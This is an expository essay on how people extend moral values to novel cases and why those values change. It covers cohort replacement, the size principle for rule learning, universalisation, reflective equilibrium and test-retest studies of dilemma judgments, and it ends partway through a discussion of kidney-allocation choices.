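# How human moral values extend to new situations and why they change over time

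## The basic terms of moral extrapolation and moral change

Moral extrapolation means using existing values to judge a case unlike those that shaped them. Moral change is a lasting shift in what people judge right or wrong. The two often occur together. When hospitals adopted mechanical ventilators and surgeons learned to transplant organs, doctors and families faced patients whose hearts kept beating after their brains had stopped working, and nothing in their upbringing had taught them whether such a patient was alive. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) lists this among the cases where scholars claim a technology changed values: medicine introduced the notion of brain death, and norms for dealing with the dead and the nearly dead changed with it.

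That history raises two separate questions. The first is how a person gets from existing values to a verdict on a new case. For a doctor with firm views about care and killing, it is not obvious what those views imply for the patient on the ventilator. The second is why a population's moral judgments change over decades, even on familiar subjects. Sex outside marriage was a very old subject when the birth control pill arrived, yet many societies came to judge it differently in the years that followed. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a person may judge unfamiliar cases well without ever revising a view on a familiar one, and a society's verdicts may shift even if no adult in it changes their mind.

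Psychologists, sociologists, demographers, anthropologists and philosophers all study parts of how moral values extend to new situations and change over time. Until recently, few of them treated moral change as a subject of its own. According to Eriksen and Hämäläinen's *Moral Change in Philosophy and Anthropology*, anthropologists usually treated it as part of social change, while philosophers preferred to look for what is universal and unchanging in ethics. As a result, the vocabulary comes from several disciplines, and the same word can mean different things.

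### Values, judgments and novel cases

A moral value is a lasting concern or standard, such as honesty or concern for the suffering of animals, by which a person judges acts, people or arrangements right or wrong. A moral judgment is a verdict on a particular case, such as that a certain lie was wrong or a certain law is unfair. This definition of a value is close to one by the psychologists Schwartz and Bilsky, which van de Poel quotes. They describe values as beliefs about desirable end states or behaviour that hold across specific situations, guide people's choices and evaluations, and differ in importance. Holding across situations matters most for extrapolation, because a standard tied to a single situation could not be applied to the next one.

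People's moral judgments can change while their values stay the same. Before COVID-19, as Eriksen and Hämäläinen point out, people in most European and American settings thought coughing into the air in public was gross but fairly harmless. After the outbreak, they condemned it as reckless. Their values of caring for others and not harming people nearby may not have changed, but they had learned how dangerous a cough could be. Surveys of moral opinion mostly record judgments, so a change in the answers doesn't show whether people's values changed or only their beliefs about the facts.

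A novel case is a situation that differs from those in which a person's values formed, in a way that could matter morally. An unfamiliar situation isn't always a novel case. Someone who learned as a child not to steal from a shop with a cashier meets nothing morally new at a self-service checkout. The patient on the ventilator is a novel case because a heartbeat and a working brain had always gone together, and now a heart could keep beating after the brain had stopped working. The definition says "could matter" because people often disagree about whether the difference matters.

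Extrapolation means reaching a judgment on a novel case from values already held. Machine-learning writers call it generalising out of distribution, where the distribution is the range of examples from which a system learned. A commenter on *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of responses to a book on the dangers of AI, calls a thing out of distribution for a model when the model cannot respond to it properly without an update. By that definition, nobody could generalise out of distribution, because any case a person handled correctly at once would count as in distribution. Evidence can bear on whether people extrapolate if novelty depends on the features of the case rather than on how well the judge handles it.

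### Three kinds of value change

Values themselves also change, and they do so in more than one way. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, distinguishes replacement, development and refinement, with an everyday example of each:

- In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. Anna used to eat meat; she comes to think differently about the moral standing of animals, and adopts a vegetarian diet.
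- In development, a person adds a value and gives up none. Bob has long valued courage and comes to value compassion as well.
- In refinement, a person keeps the value but holds a more detailed version of it. Clara once took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things. Later she also counts it as dishonest to deceive somebody without stating any falsehood.

Ammann counts a change of values as genuine only if it shows in how the person reasons and acts and could have gone differently. Clara might instead have worked out which white lies she finds acceptable, or how far one must go to prevent a misunderstanding. If only one path had been open to her, it would be more accurate to say that a value she already held had unfolded. Obeying at gunpoint does not qualify either, because the person's values stay the same.

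A sceptic can reply that the deepest values never change and that everything else is a means to them. In Ammann's illustration of this objection, someone wants a yellow box because it holds chocolates, then loses interest on learning that it is empty, but still likes chocolate as much as before. The example of the cough during the pandemic has much the same structure. Ammann's position is compatible with some values being much harder to change than others, but not with deepest values that never change.

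According to Schwartz's theory, as van de Poel summarises it, all people share the same ten basic values, whose relative importance can change, but no new basic values can appear. On this theory, Bob already held compassion, or the basic value it belongs to, and it rose in his ranking rather than being newly acquired. It is hard to say how much of this disagreement is about Bob and how much is about how to count values. The two descriptions may well lead to the same predictions about what he will do next.

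The line between extrapolating a value and changing it is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. Ammann argues that people have limited minds and start with an incomplete picture of the world, so they eventually meet situations on which they have no stance, and that forming one already changes their values. The argument is persuasive when the existing value does not cover the new situation, as when Clara's first idea of honesty did not cover deception without a false statement. It is weaker when the value plainly applies. Someone who condemns a cough in a crowded train applies a rule against endangering others to a previously unknown danger, and it is not clear that the rule has changed. Many real cases fall between these two.

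### A town of 100 adults

Researchers divide change in whole populations into age, period and cohort effects, which Fosse and Winship (2019) define in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*. Age effects are changes over the course of people's lives. Period effects come from the events of particular years and typically change people of all ages at about the same time. A cohort is the people born in the same span of years, and cohort effects arise as younger cohorts with different characteristics replace older ones. The encyclopedia entry *Age-Period-Cohort Model* uses the American civil rights movement to distinguish period from cohort effects. The movement had a period effect if it changed ideas about race among Americans of all ages, and a cohort effect if it mainly changed the ideas of the young.

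An invented town shows why the distinction matters. It has 100 adults, of whom 30 approve of some practice. Twenty years later, 50 of its 100 adults approve. In the meantime, 30 adults have died, 30 young people have reached adulthood, and nobody has moved in or out. At least three histories fit these totals.

| History | Approvers at the start | Approvers who died | Approvers among the 30 new adults | Net gain among the 70 who lived through | Approvers at the end |
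|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People changed their minds | 30 | −9 | +9 | +20 | 50 |
| The young replaced the old | 30 | −4 | +24 | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 30 | −4 | +14 | +10 | 50 |

In the first history, the people who died and the new adults hold the same mix of views as the town did at the start, so turnover has no net effect. The whole rise comes from people who disapproved and now approve. In the second, none of the 70 people who lived through the twenty years changed position. Only 4 of the 30 who died had approved, while 24 of the 30 new adults do, which raises the total by 20. The third history combines a smaller gap between the generations with ten changes of mind. *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, an analysis of American survey answers from the 1970s and 1980s, calls shifts within a cohort "conversion" and the succession of cohorts "replacement".

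Fosse and Winship credit the demographer Norman Ryder with the insight that massive social change can occur even though no individual has changed. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, Ryder (1985) describes a "demographic metabolism" in which new cohorts keep entering a society, allowing it to outlive its members and giving it an opportunity to change each time.

Individuals can also change their minds without changing the total. Suppose people in every generation of the town tend to approve of the practice when young and turn against it in middle age. Many people then change their minds, but the total stays at 30 as long as the mix of ages stays constant. Fosse and Winship make a similar point about vocabulary. It probably grows in early life and declines in old age, but this would substantially affect a population's average only if the share of middle-aged people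 rose or fell.

The kind of survey determines what a researcher can learn about the town. A repeated cross-section asks a new sample the same questions each time, and its overall figures would be 30 per cent and then 50 per cent in all three histories. If it also records birth years, researchers can compare cohorts. A panel survey interviews the same people several times, so it can show who changed, including changes that offset each other in the net figures. A net gain of 20 people, for example, might consist of 30 who came to approve and 10 who stopped. But people who age twenty years also live through twenty years of events, so researchers who follow a single cohort cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of events without further assumptions.

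### Individual-level and population-level accounts

Explanations of moral change work at different levels, but a single term often covers them all. In the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, *value change* includes both the formation of values over one person's lifetime and large cultural shifts between generations.

Individual updating is a lasting change in one person's moral view after new arguments, information or experience. If sleep plays a part in moral change, it does so through individual updating. Consolidation is the process, partly during sleep, by which new memories stabilise and fit into existing knowledge, and it might help turn a first reaction into a settled view. A commenter under *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* conjectures something similar, that people recoil from a new thing and then their mental models "get silently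 updated while you sleep or something". The same commenter attributes most moral progress to cohort replacement, the turnover of generations. The two views are compatible, because cohort replacement can change a society's values without any adult changing their mind.

Replacement does not explain why the young differ. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart gave one well-known answer. In van de Poel's summary, Inglehart holds that values form mainly before adulthood and change little afterwards, and that cohorts who grow up with less scarcity give more weight to freedom and autonomy. The population-level account thus rests on a claim about individual children and adolescents. Van de Poel thinks sociological explanations generally depend on claims about individuals, so an account of why a society's values shifted must eventually explain what individual people did and why it made sense to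 them.

A group's practices can also change without a change in what its members privately think. In an example van de Poel takes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, surveys in Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso find low personal support for female genital cutting, yet the practice is widespread. People may go along with it because each believes that the others approve. Such a practice could in principle decline quickly once people learned one another's real opinions, with little change in their moral values.

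Only some of the accounts are true rivals. Inglehart's claim about adults is one version of a settled disposition, a view fixed by early adulthood around which later answers vary only for a time. It competes with lasting individual updating because both are claims about the same adults over the same years. Conversion and replacement also compete, but only over how much of the total change each explains, as the third history of the town shows. Other pairs that look like alternatives may depend on each other. In *The dynamics of moral progress*, Hermann asks whether individuals with new moral insights drove changes such as the abolition of slavery, or whether altered social and economic conditions did, and argues that changes in belief and changes in institutions are deeply intertwined.

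Writers also disagree about whether individuals or only societies can extrapolate moral values. Some hold that individuals can. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities*, an essay on AI design, says people have a partly instinctive skill for handling novel situations. Others hold that only societies extrapolate, step by step. The commenter on human values believes this happens as one generation succeeds another, while the talk *Alignment is social* attributes shared judgments of what is acceptable to courts, legislatures and everyday argument.

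## How a person judges a case unlike any met before

A person's past moral judgments don't settle a novel case by themselves, because more than one rule fits those judgments. Before the ventilator, a doctor who believed that nobody may kill a patient might have counted as alive anyone with a beating heart or anyone with a working brain. Both versions of the rule led to the same judgment about every patient, so two doctors could agree about all of them and still disagree about a patient whose heart keeps beating on a ventilator after the brain has stopped working.

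Psychologists and philosophers have proposed that people may judge a new kind of case by inferring a rule from examples, reacting to the type of act, working out its consequences, asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, or comparing the case with others they have already judged. In most theories, people can use more than one of these methods.

### Inferring a rule from examples

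Adults rarely tell children exactly when a moral rule applies. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of family conversations in which parents seldom gave explicit moral instruction, and mostly said "no!" or "don't!" when they did. A child scolded for breaking a cup has to work out whether the rule also covers letting a cup fall, and whether it applies to visitors.

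Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that learners use the size principle to choose between rules that fit the same examples. If the cases under one rule all fall under another, the narrower rule is more probable. The principle also plays a part in accounts of how children learn words. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains it with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes out below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

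For moral rules, let |h| be the number of kinds of case that a candidate rule h covers. If the examples come at random from those kinds, the likelihood of n examples under the rule is:

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

Suppose a narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case, and a wide rule covers the same 4 and another 4. A child sees three violations, all of kinds that both rules cover. Their likelihood is (1/4)³, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1/512, under the wide one, so they are 8 times as likely under the narrow rule. A child who thought the two rules equally probable beforehand should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9. A child who had thought the wide rule 8 times as probable should now be undecided. One violation of a kind that only the wide rule covers would eliminate the narrow rule, however many earlier examples had supported it.

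Nichols and his co-workers used the principle to explain why people distinguish between doing something and letting it happen. A rule against causing an outcome is narrower than a rule against causing or allowing it. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes their experiments, in which participants saw sample violations where someone caused a certain outcome by acting. Participants extended the rule to other acts and other outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. The experimenters had to include such failures among the examples to teach participants that the rule covered them too.

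One example may be enough for people to infer a narrow rule. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants who saw a single person intentionally cause an outcome inferred that the rule prohibited causing it but not allowing it. In the invented case above, one example favours the narrow rule only 2 to 1, so the size principle is probably not the whole explanation. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also form an overhypothesis, a general expectation about what rules are like. Most rules they have learned prohibit acts, so they expect the next one to do so as well. An innate bias towards such rules could have the same effect, but it would not explain why earlier rules influence how people interpret a new one.

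Learners also have to decide whom a rule covers. In the main experiment by Partington and colleagues, 480 adults saw an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, and about a third of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. Participants then watched a video that labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as violations, and judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. If the rule applied to everyone, four violators in a row would be unlikely to all come from a small minority, but could easily all come from a large majority.

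| Share of islanders in the group with the four violators | Probability of a rule for everyone, by the formula | Adults' judgments that applied the rule to the other group | Starting odds for a wide rule that would reconcile the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |

The adults responded to group size as the size principle predicts, but much more weakly. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone. The last column shows how strong that bias would have to be if the share of judgments were one learner's degree of belief. No single starting bias fits all three rows. Participants may not have treated the four examples as independent draws. An experimenter who points to four Glerks in a row may have chosen to show Glerks, which would make the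 four examples weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

Learners need some bias towards wide rules. Partington and colleagues explain that a learner who considered every possible rule equally likely at the start would always prefer the one that covered only the examples seen, and so would never generalise. In their second study, with 120 children, the bias was strongest among the youngest. When the violators came from a 20 per cent minority, five- and six-year-olds applied the rule to everybody, including a visitor from elsewhere, in 62 per cent of usable trials, compared with 24 per cent for seven- and eight-year-olds. How far a learner extends a rule to new cases therefore depends partly on what they expected of rules before seeing any examples.

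Some new acts fall under no known rule. In *Rational rules*, Nichols argues that people learn a principle of liberty, which permits whatever no rule forbids, so they would judge such acts permissible by default. They could learn this principle from the way adults teach. If adults who want to be helpful mention only what is forbidden, a child can reasonably assume that everything else is allowed.

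The patient on the ventilator is a harder case for this account. In the formula, a wide rule loses probability because it covers cases that could have appeared among the examples but didn't. Before ventilators existed, no patient with a beating heart and a dead brain could have appeared among the examples, so the absence of such patients was not evidence for a narrow rule. The doctor would have to rely on expectations about rules in general, and it is not obvious which expectation applies.

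May also objects that the learner's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. A child in a society with a cruel rule could rationally infer that rule. May also notes that many everyday wrongs are omissions or side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A complete account would have to explain how people learn both the narrow rules and the wide ones that cover such wrongs.

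*Learning social rules* makes a related criticism. Caution about generalising makes sense for arbitrary rules, but a moral rule should have a purpose, and someone who understands that purpose can extend the rule to cases where it serves that purpose. The post compares this to geometry, where a pupil who sees that the formula for the area of a parallelogram works by turning the shape into a rectangle can use the idea elsewhere and tell where it will not work. Asking about purposes can also expose a bad rule. For example, it is hard to think of a purpose for voting rights that would apply to men but not to women. People surely reason this way sometimes, but the experiments on sample violations were not designed to measure how often.

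### Aversion to acts and calculation of outcomes

People also judge acts that nobody has taught them a specific rule for, often immediately. Much of the research on these reactions uses sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to harm one person to save several. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five, but not to push a stranger in front of a train to save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene argued that pushing someone provokes a strong emotional reaction, while diverting the train leaves people freer to reason about the numbers.

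Cushman (2013) replaces that contrast with one from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. One process assigns value to acts themselves, based on past experience. The other assigns value to acts based on their expected outcomes, derived from a model of how the world works. Ayars (2016) applies this proposal to the stranger on the footbridge. People assign a positive value to saving five lives and a negative value to pushing the stranger, and the two conflict. Either value may come from a feeling.

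The process that values acts directly, known as model-free learning, needs very little information. In a simple version, each experience moves the stored value of an act part of the way towards the latest result:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a child shoves other children and each time gets a scolding worth −10. If α is 0.5, the value of shoving goes from 0 to −5, then to −7.5, then to −8.75. The child keeps only this value and no record of why shoving was bad, so the child is still averse to shoving when a shove would get somebody out of the path of a car.

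Model-based learning takes more effort. The person lists what might follow from an act, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and adds up the results. If each death counts as −1 and the outcomes are certain, pushing the stranger comes to −1 and doing nothing comes to −5. Pushing therefore has the higher value, despite the person's stored aversion to it.

A person with no experience of an act has no stored value for it, so model-free learning alone can't produce a judgment. Yet people recoil from the idea of pushing a stranger off a footbridge, though hardly anyone has done it. The aversion must carry over from more familiar acts, such as shoving in a playground. The formula doesn't specify which acts count as the same type. A doctor might feel a strong aversion to switching off a ventilator if they class it as killing, and almost none if they class it as turning off a machine.

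*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) adds a Pavlovian system that responds reflexively to rewards and punishments. It might produce a reaction to blood or screaming even when the act is unfamiliar, though that would cover only some new cases. A person can calculate outcomes without any history with the act, but needs a reasonable idea of what will happen and a value for each result. A doctor could predict quite well what would happen to the patient after the ventilator stopped, but that would not settle whether the patient died as a result or was already dead.

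Learned aversion also can't be the same as moral judgment. A child who has burned a hand avoids the stove without thinking that touching it is wrong, so something else must turn aversion into condemnation. If aversions from past punishment explain moral judgments, people with different histories of punishment should judge the same act differently, other things being equal. When the theory was new, there was little evidence that they did.

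Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, give rules a larger role in moral judgment. They rewrote the dilemmas to minimise their emotional force, and participants still accepted one version and rejected the other. Explanations based on strong emotion have difficulty explaining this result. Cushman's theory has less difficulty, since a person can attach a negative value to an act without feeling much about it.

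Nichols also doubts that children learn rules such as "respect your elders" by trial and error, since parents can simply state them. May, in his review, thinks both instruction and trial and error matter. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list the exceptions. Children learn over time that nobody punishes certain white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much. On that view, experience fills in details that the stated rule leaves open, and a new case may well involve those details.

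### Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it

Some acts seem wrong even though they break no rule, cause no harm and provoke no strong feeling. Skipping a national election is one example, because a single vote almost never changes the result. People often object to such acts by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) call this process universalisation and test whether it guides people's judgments.

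Their main experiment concerned a lake where 20 people on holiday go fishing. A new hook catches many more fish. Nothing bad will happen if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and asks the others about their plans. In one version of the story, none of them is interested. In the other, all 19 would like to use it, but each has decided against it out of concern for the fish. In both versions, no rule forbids the hook, and John knows that nobody else will use it, so his using it will do no harm.

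When nobody else was interested, 76 per cent of participants found John's act acceptable, compared with 44 per cent when everyone else was. Someone who judged only by actual outcomes or existing rules should give the same answer in both cases.

Levine and colleagues explain the difference by comparing two imaginary worlds. In one, everybody feels bound not to use the hook. In the other, everybody feels free to use it, and those who want to do so go ahead. Their model gives the probability that a person will judge the act acceptable:

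P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

U(0) is how well things go overall if nobody acts, and U(nᵢ) is how well they go if everyone who is interested acts. τ sets how strongly the difference between them affects the judgment, and β sets whether the person leans towards approval or disapproval when there is no difference. If U(0) is 0, a collapse of the fish population is −1, τ is 3 and β is −1, the probability of approval is about 73 per cent when few people are interested and about 12 per cent when enough are interested to cause the collapse. These values are invented, but they show how the verdict on John can change when only what other people want has changed.

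The number of interested people matters because taking the question "What if everyone did that?" literally leads to absurd results. It would imply that becoming a dentist is wrong, since society would fall apart if everyone became one. Yet everyone is free to become a dentist, and this causes no problem because most people don't want to.

Participants might instead have taken the other fishers' restraint as a sign of a social norm against the hook. In a second experiment, the other fishers were all interested in the hook but abstained out of attachment to traditional methods, and knew nothing of any danger to the fish. John's act was acceptable to 51 per cent of participants when the story included a point at which the fish population would collapse, and to 93 per cent when the story ruled out such a point. The other fishers behaved the same way in both versions, so a norm inferred from their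 behaviour can't explain the difference.

A further experiment tested whose interests people consider. This time John ran a tour boat, had no stake in the fish, and wanted to use a new motor oil that would kill them if too many boats used it. Approval still fell, from 71 per cent when interest in the oil was low to 42 per cent when it was high. Participants evidently counted the losses to the fishers, and did not just ask whether John's plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, which is how some Kantian philosophers understand the test.

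These results do not show that most people universalise. When participants judged the same story with six different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent approved every time and 18 per cent disapproved every time. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly at about the number where the harm began. The analysis also excluded many people who failed the control questions, including 394 of the 1,000 recruits in the first fishing experiment and half of the 700 in the one with six numbers. Some of these questions checked whether participants accepted that nobody else would use the hook. The exclusions make the remaining judgments easier to interpret, but the percentages describe only people who accepted a rather artificial story.

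People's stated reasons are weaker evidence than changes in their judgments. In another study, participants found "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" a convincing explanation in 77 per cent of responses about acts such as overfishing. But they also found it convincing in 52 per cent of responses about straightforward harms such as hitting someone, where there is little need to imagine everybody joining in.

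The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that universalising appeared only in adults, and usually after philosophical training. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to approve if nobody else wanted a stone than if others did. But when they heard both versions, 79 per cent gave the same answer each time. Of those who changed their answer, 26 did so in the direction the model predicts and 11 did the opposite. Some children may universalise at an early age, but these results are weak evidence that any particular child does.

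Universalisation is useful for new cases because its result is also a candidate rule. Someone who decides that John should not use the hook can apply "don't use the hooks" to the next person without repeating the reasoning. But they first have to choose which principle to universalise. John's act on 17 July could come under "everybody may use the hook", "everybody named John may use the hook" or "everybody may use the hook on 17 July", and Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the relevant one. Universalising also requires a view of which outcomes are bad, so it would be little help to the doctor at the ventilator. Asking what would happen if all doctors felt free to switch off ventilators does not settle whether switching one off harms the patient.

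Unusual cases can also arise under a familiar rule. Sydney Levine, Edmond Awad and colleagues used stories set in places such as a deli, an airport and a queue for a toilet to study when people think it is acceptable to cut in line. People considered what the person wanted, how much the others would lose, and what the queue was for, rather than treating the rule as absolute. For example, someone who needs only a clean spoon from the deli counter delays the others by a few seconds, and any of them might need the same favour another day.

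This flexibility fits the results of Nichols and Mallon's third experiment, in which people distinguished between whether an act broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong, all things considered. A person can therefore recognise that a rule covers a new case and still decide that breaking it is acceptable.

### Treating like cases alike

People can also judge a new case without a general rule, by comparing it with a case they have already judged. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this consistency reasoning. When people notice that they have judged, or are about to judge, two cases that seem alike differently, they look for a morally relevant difference between the cases. If they find none, they have a reason to change one of the verdicts. Individuals do this informally all the time, and courts have a formal version in precedent.

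May recounts how Kumar and Campbell apply the idea to attitudes towards gay people in the United States. Many Americans came to love and respect children, friends, colleagues and fellow churchgoers who later came out as gay. A parent might then ask how they could respect their daughter's relationship and still reject other relationships like it. Many people resolved the conflict by accepting gay people in general. May notes that this is very different from inferring a rule from sample violations, since nobody in authority had to supply new examples. The account is plausible, but the same change might also have come from affection, or from seeing other people change their minds, so evidence that attitudes shifted doesn't show that individuals reasoned this way.

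Consistency alone doesn't determine which verdict should change. The parent could also have become consistent by rejecting the daughter's relationship. Affection, rather than consistency, made that harder for many people. People can also keep both verdicts by finding a difference between the cases and persuading themselves that it matters.

Comparison is especially uncertain when a new case resembles two old ones. The patient on the ventilator was warm and had a pulse, like someone asleep, but had no working brain and would never wake, like someone who had died. Two doctors could both try to treat like cases alike and still disagree, because one who relied on the first resemblance would continue treatment and one who relied on the second would stop.

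Philosophers often combine comparing cases with reasoning from principles. In *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, Lerner and Leslie (2013) describe a familiar difficulty in ethics, in which someone accepts a general principle but judges a particular case in a way that contradicts it, and must give up the judgment or revise the principle. Those they call generalists favour the principle by default, while particularists favour the judgment.

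The political philosopher John Rawls recommended that a person start with the moral judgments they are most confident in and look for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person sometimes revises the principle and sometimes the judgment, and continues until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. It is always provisional, because a new case can upset it.

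Suppose a doctor accepts the principle that surgeons may never remove a heart from a living patient. The doctor also believes that a patient on a ventilator is alive, and that it would be right to use that patient's heart to save someone else. These three beliefs can't all be true. The doctor could make them consistent by deciding that the patient is dead, that the principle has an exception, or that the transplant would be wrong.

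Critics of reflective equilibrium object that people who begin with different convictions may end with different views that are each coherent, and that a prejudice can survive if a person adjusts everything else to fit it. A defender can reply that wider comparison makes a prejudice harder to keep, because it has to fit with many more beliefs. Rawls offered the method mainly to justify moral views, and it is much more orderly than most people's thinking about a new case.

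### Recognising a case that does not fit

All these processes depend on first choosing which features of the case matter. Stuart Armstrong, who writes about how AI systems might learn human values, treats this choice as central. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, he imagines a company that makes teddy bears partly from cloned human brain tissue. The teddies are semi-sentient and serve as their owners' personal assistants and companions. Armstrong expects most readers to feel that they need more time and information before judging this. The human tissue makes him uncomfortable, but he points out that the teddies are not human and that people already have relationships with less sentient beings, such as pets. He would want to know whether the teddies could suffer and what preferences, if any, they had.

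Armstrong describes how a person judges an unfamiliar case in three steps. The person first notices that the situation does not fit their usual concepts. They then work out which concepts might apply and whether they need a new one. Finally, they weigh these concepts against one another and reach a verdict. If a new concept proves useful, the person keeps it for later cases. Brain death fits this description well, since doctors who had the concept could apply it to the next similar patient without starting again.

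Each step can go wrong. A person may not notice that a case is new, and so apply an old rule. Choosing the right concepts is even harder. Armstrong observes that someone can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal, by leaving out the central features and dwelling on secondary ones. Careful weighing later cannot make up for that. He thinks people select the central features largely by instinct, which would make the selection hard to study by asking them. His account is a sketch based on examples, and it does not specify how people recognise what is central.

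Armstrong believes that people generally manage to extend their values to such cases "in non-stupid ways", and that their conclusions rarely lead to disaster when they have to act on them. This is an impression that the teddy bear example doesn't test. Armstrong also concedes that people's conclusions may depend heavily on how they hear about a case and which analogies they think of first. Someone who first compares the teddy to a pet may ask whether its owner treats it well, while someone who first compares it to a servant may ask whether anybody should own it at all.

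## How reliable judgments of unfamiliar cases are

Armstrong's impression that people extend their values sensibly is hard to check directly, because nobody has a set of correct answers for novel cases. But a study can test at least three kinds of reliability. The first is whether a person gives the same verdict on the same case a week later. The second is whether the verdict stays the same when only irrelevant features change, such as the wording of the question. The third is whether it matches what the person does or endorses once the imagined case becomes real.

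Failing one of the three tests is more informative than passing them all, since a prejudice can be steady enough to pass and still be wrong. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that two incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. A person who gives both has made at least one mistake, even if nobody can tell which verdict is wrong. There is at least some ground for trusting the later verdict if the person changed their mind for a good reason, but none if they changed it for no reason.

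### The same dilemma a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas and to judge them again six to eight days later. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The characters had new names the second time, to make participants less likely to remember the stories. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so a different order can't explain any changes in their judgments.

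On average, 49 per cent of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so they were usually more than small shifts around the midpoint. Of the original participants, 241 gave usable answers in a third round about a week after the second.

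| What the character could do | Reversed between first and second round | Reversed between second and third round |
|---|---|---|
| Divert poison gas from five workers to one | 20% | 16% |
| Lure a shark away from five swimmers towards one | 16% | 17% |
| Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the others go free | 16% | 15% |
| Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | 12% | 10% |
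| Push a man off a footbridge to stop a railway car | 10% | 7% |
| Kill a healthy patient to give five others organs | 8% | 6% |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly three to six points either way, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between the gas and surgeon cases is large enough to take seriously. Perhaps few people found the surgeon's choice hard to judge.

The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high if the participant had already reversed between the first and second. If good reasons had prompted the earlier reversals, participants should generally have stuck to their new verdicts. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking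 did little to predict who would change.

This is decent evidence against the idea that most of the changes came from reasoning, but it isn't conclusive. People often don't know why they changed their minds, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge. Someone who sees good reasons on both sides might also go back and forth because they keep thinking about the case.

In an earlier study, Helzer and colleagues (2017) interpreted what looks like the same result more favorably. They concluded in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* that moral judgment is robustly consistent. In their study, 122 adults answered yes or no to five sacrificial dilemmas and answered again at least eight days later. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.66, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found 0.66 and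 describe their result as a replication.

But the two figures measure slightly different things. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers across the five dilemmas, then compared the averages. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong computed a correlation for each dilemma, then averaged the correlations. Averaging answers first lets chance fluctuations cancel out, much as a student's average over a year is steadier than the mark on any one exam. Helzer and colleagues also tested two larger groups, of 130 and 327 adults. Each person made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect how willing people are to sacrifice one person to save several. The researchers found near-perfect consistency once they aggregated the decisions.

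People differ in lasting ways in how willing they are to sacrifice one person for several, but a single verdict is a poor guide to the verdict the same person will give next week. The single verdict matters more when people extend their values to new situations, because a doctor facing an unprecedented case, for example, has one decision to make and can't average it with 31 others.

### Easy and hard choices about kidneys

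In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that people's judgments about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable, on three measures, as their answers to two questionnaires made up of general moral statements. Unusual scenarios such as runaway trains therefore don't seem to make people's judgments especially inconsistent, even though they set one moral concern against another.

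Difficulty seems to affect how consistently people judge a case. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs were repeated in every session, with the patients' positions swapped and their features reordered. In the second of two studies, which had 82 participants, one repeated pair set a patient who would gain 20 years of life against one who would gain 10. The first patient was also less overweight, had a dependent relative and, unlike the second, would be able to work. Almost everyone chose the first patient, and individuals gave the same answer 99.6 per cent of the time.

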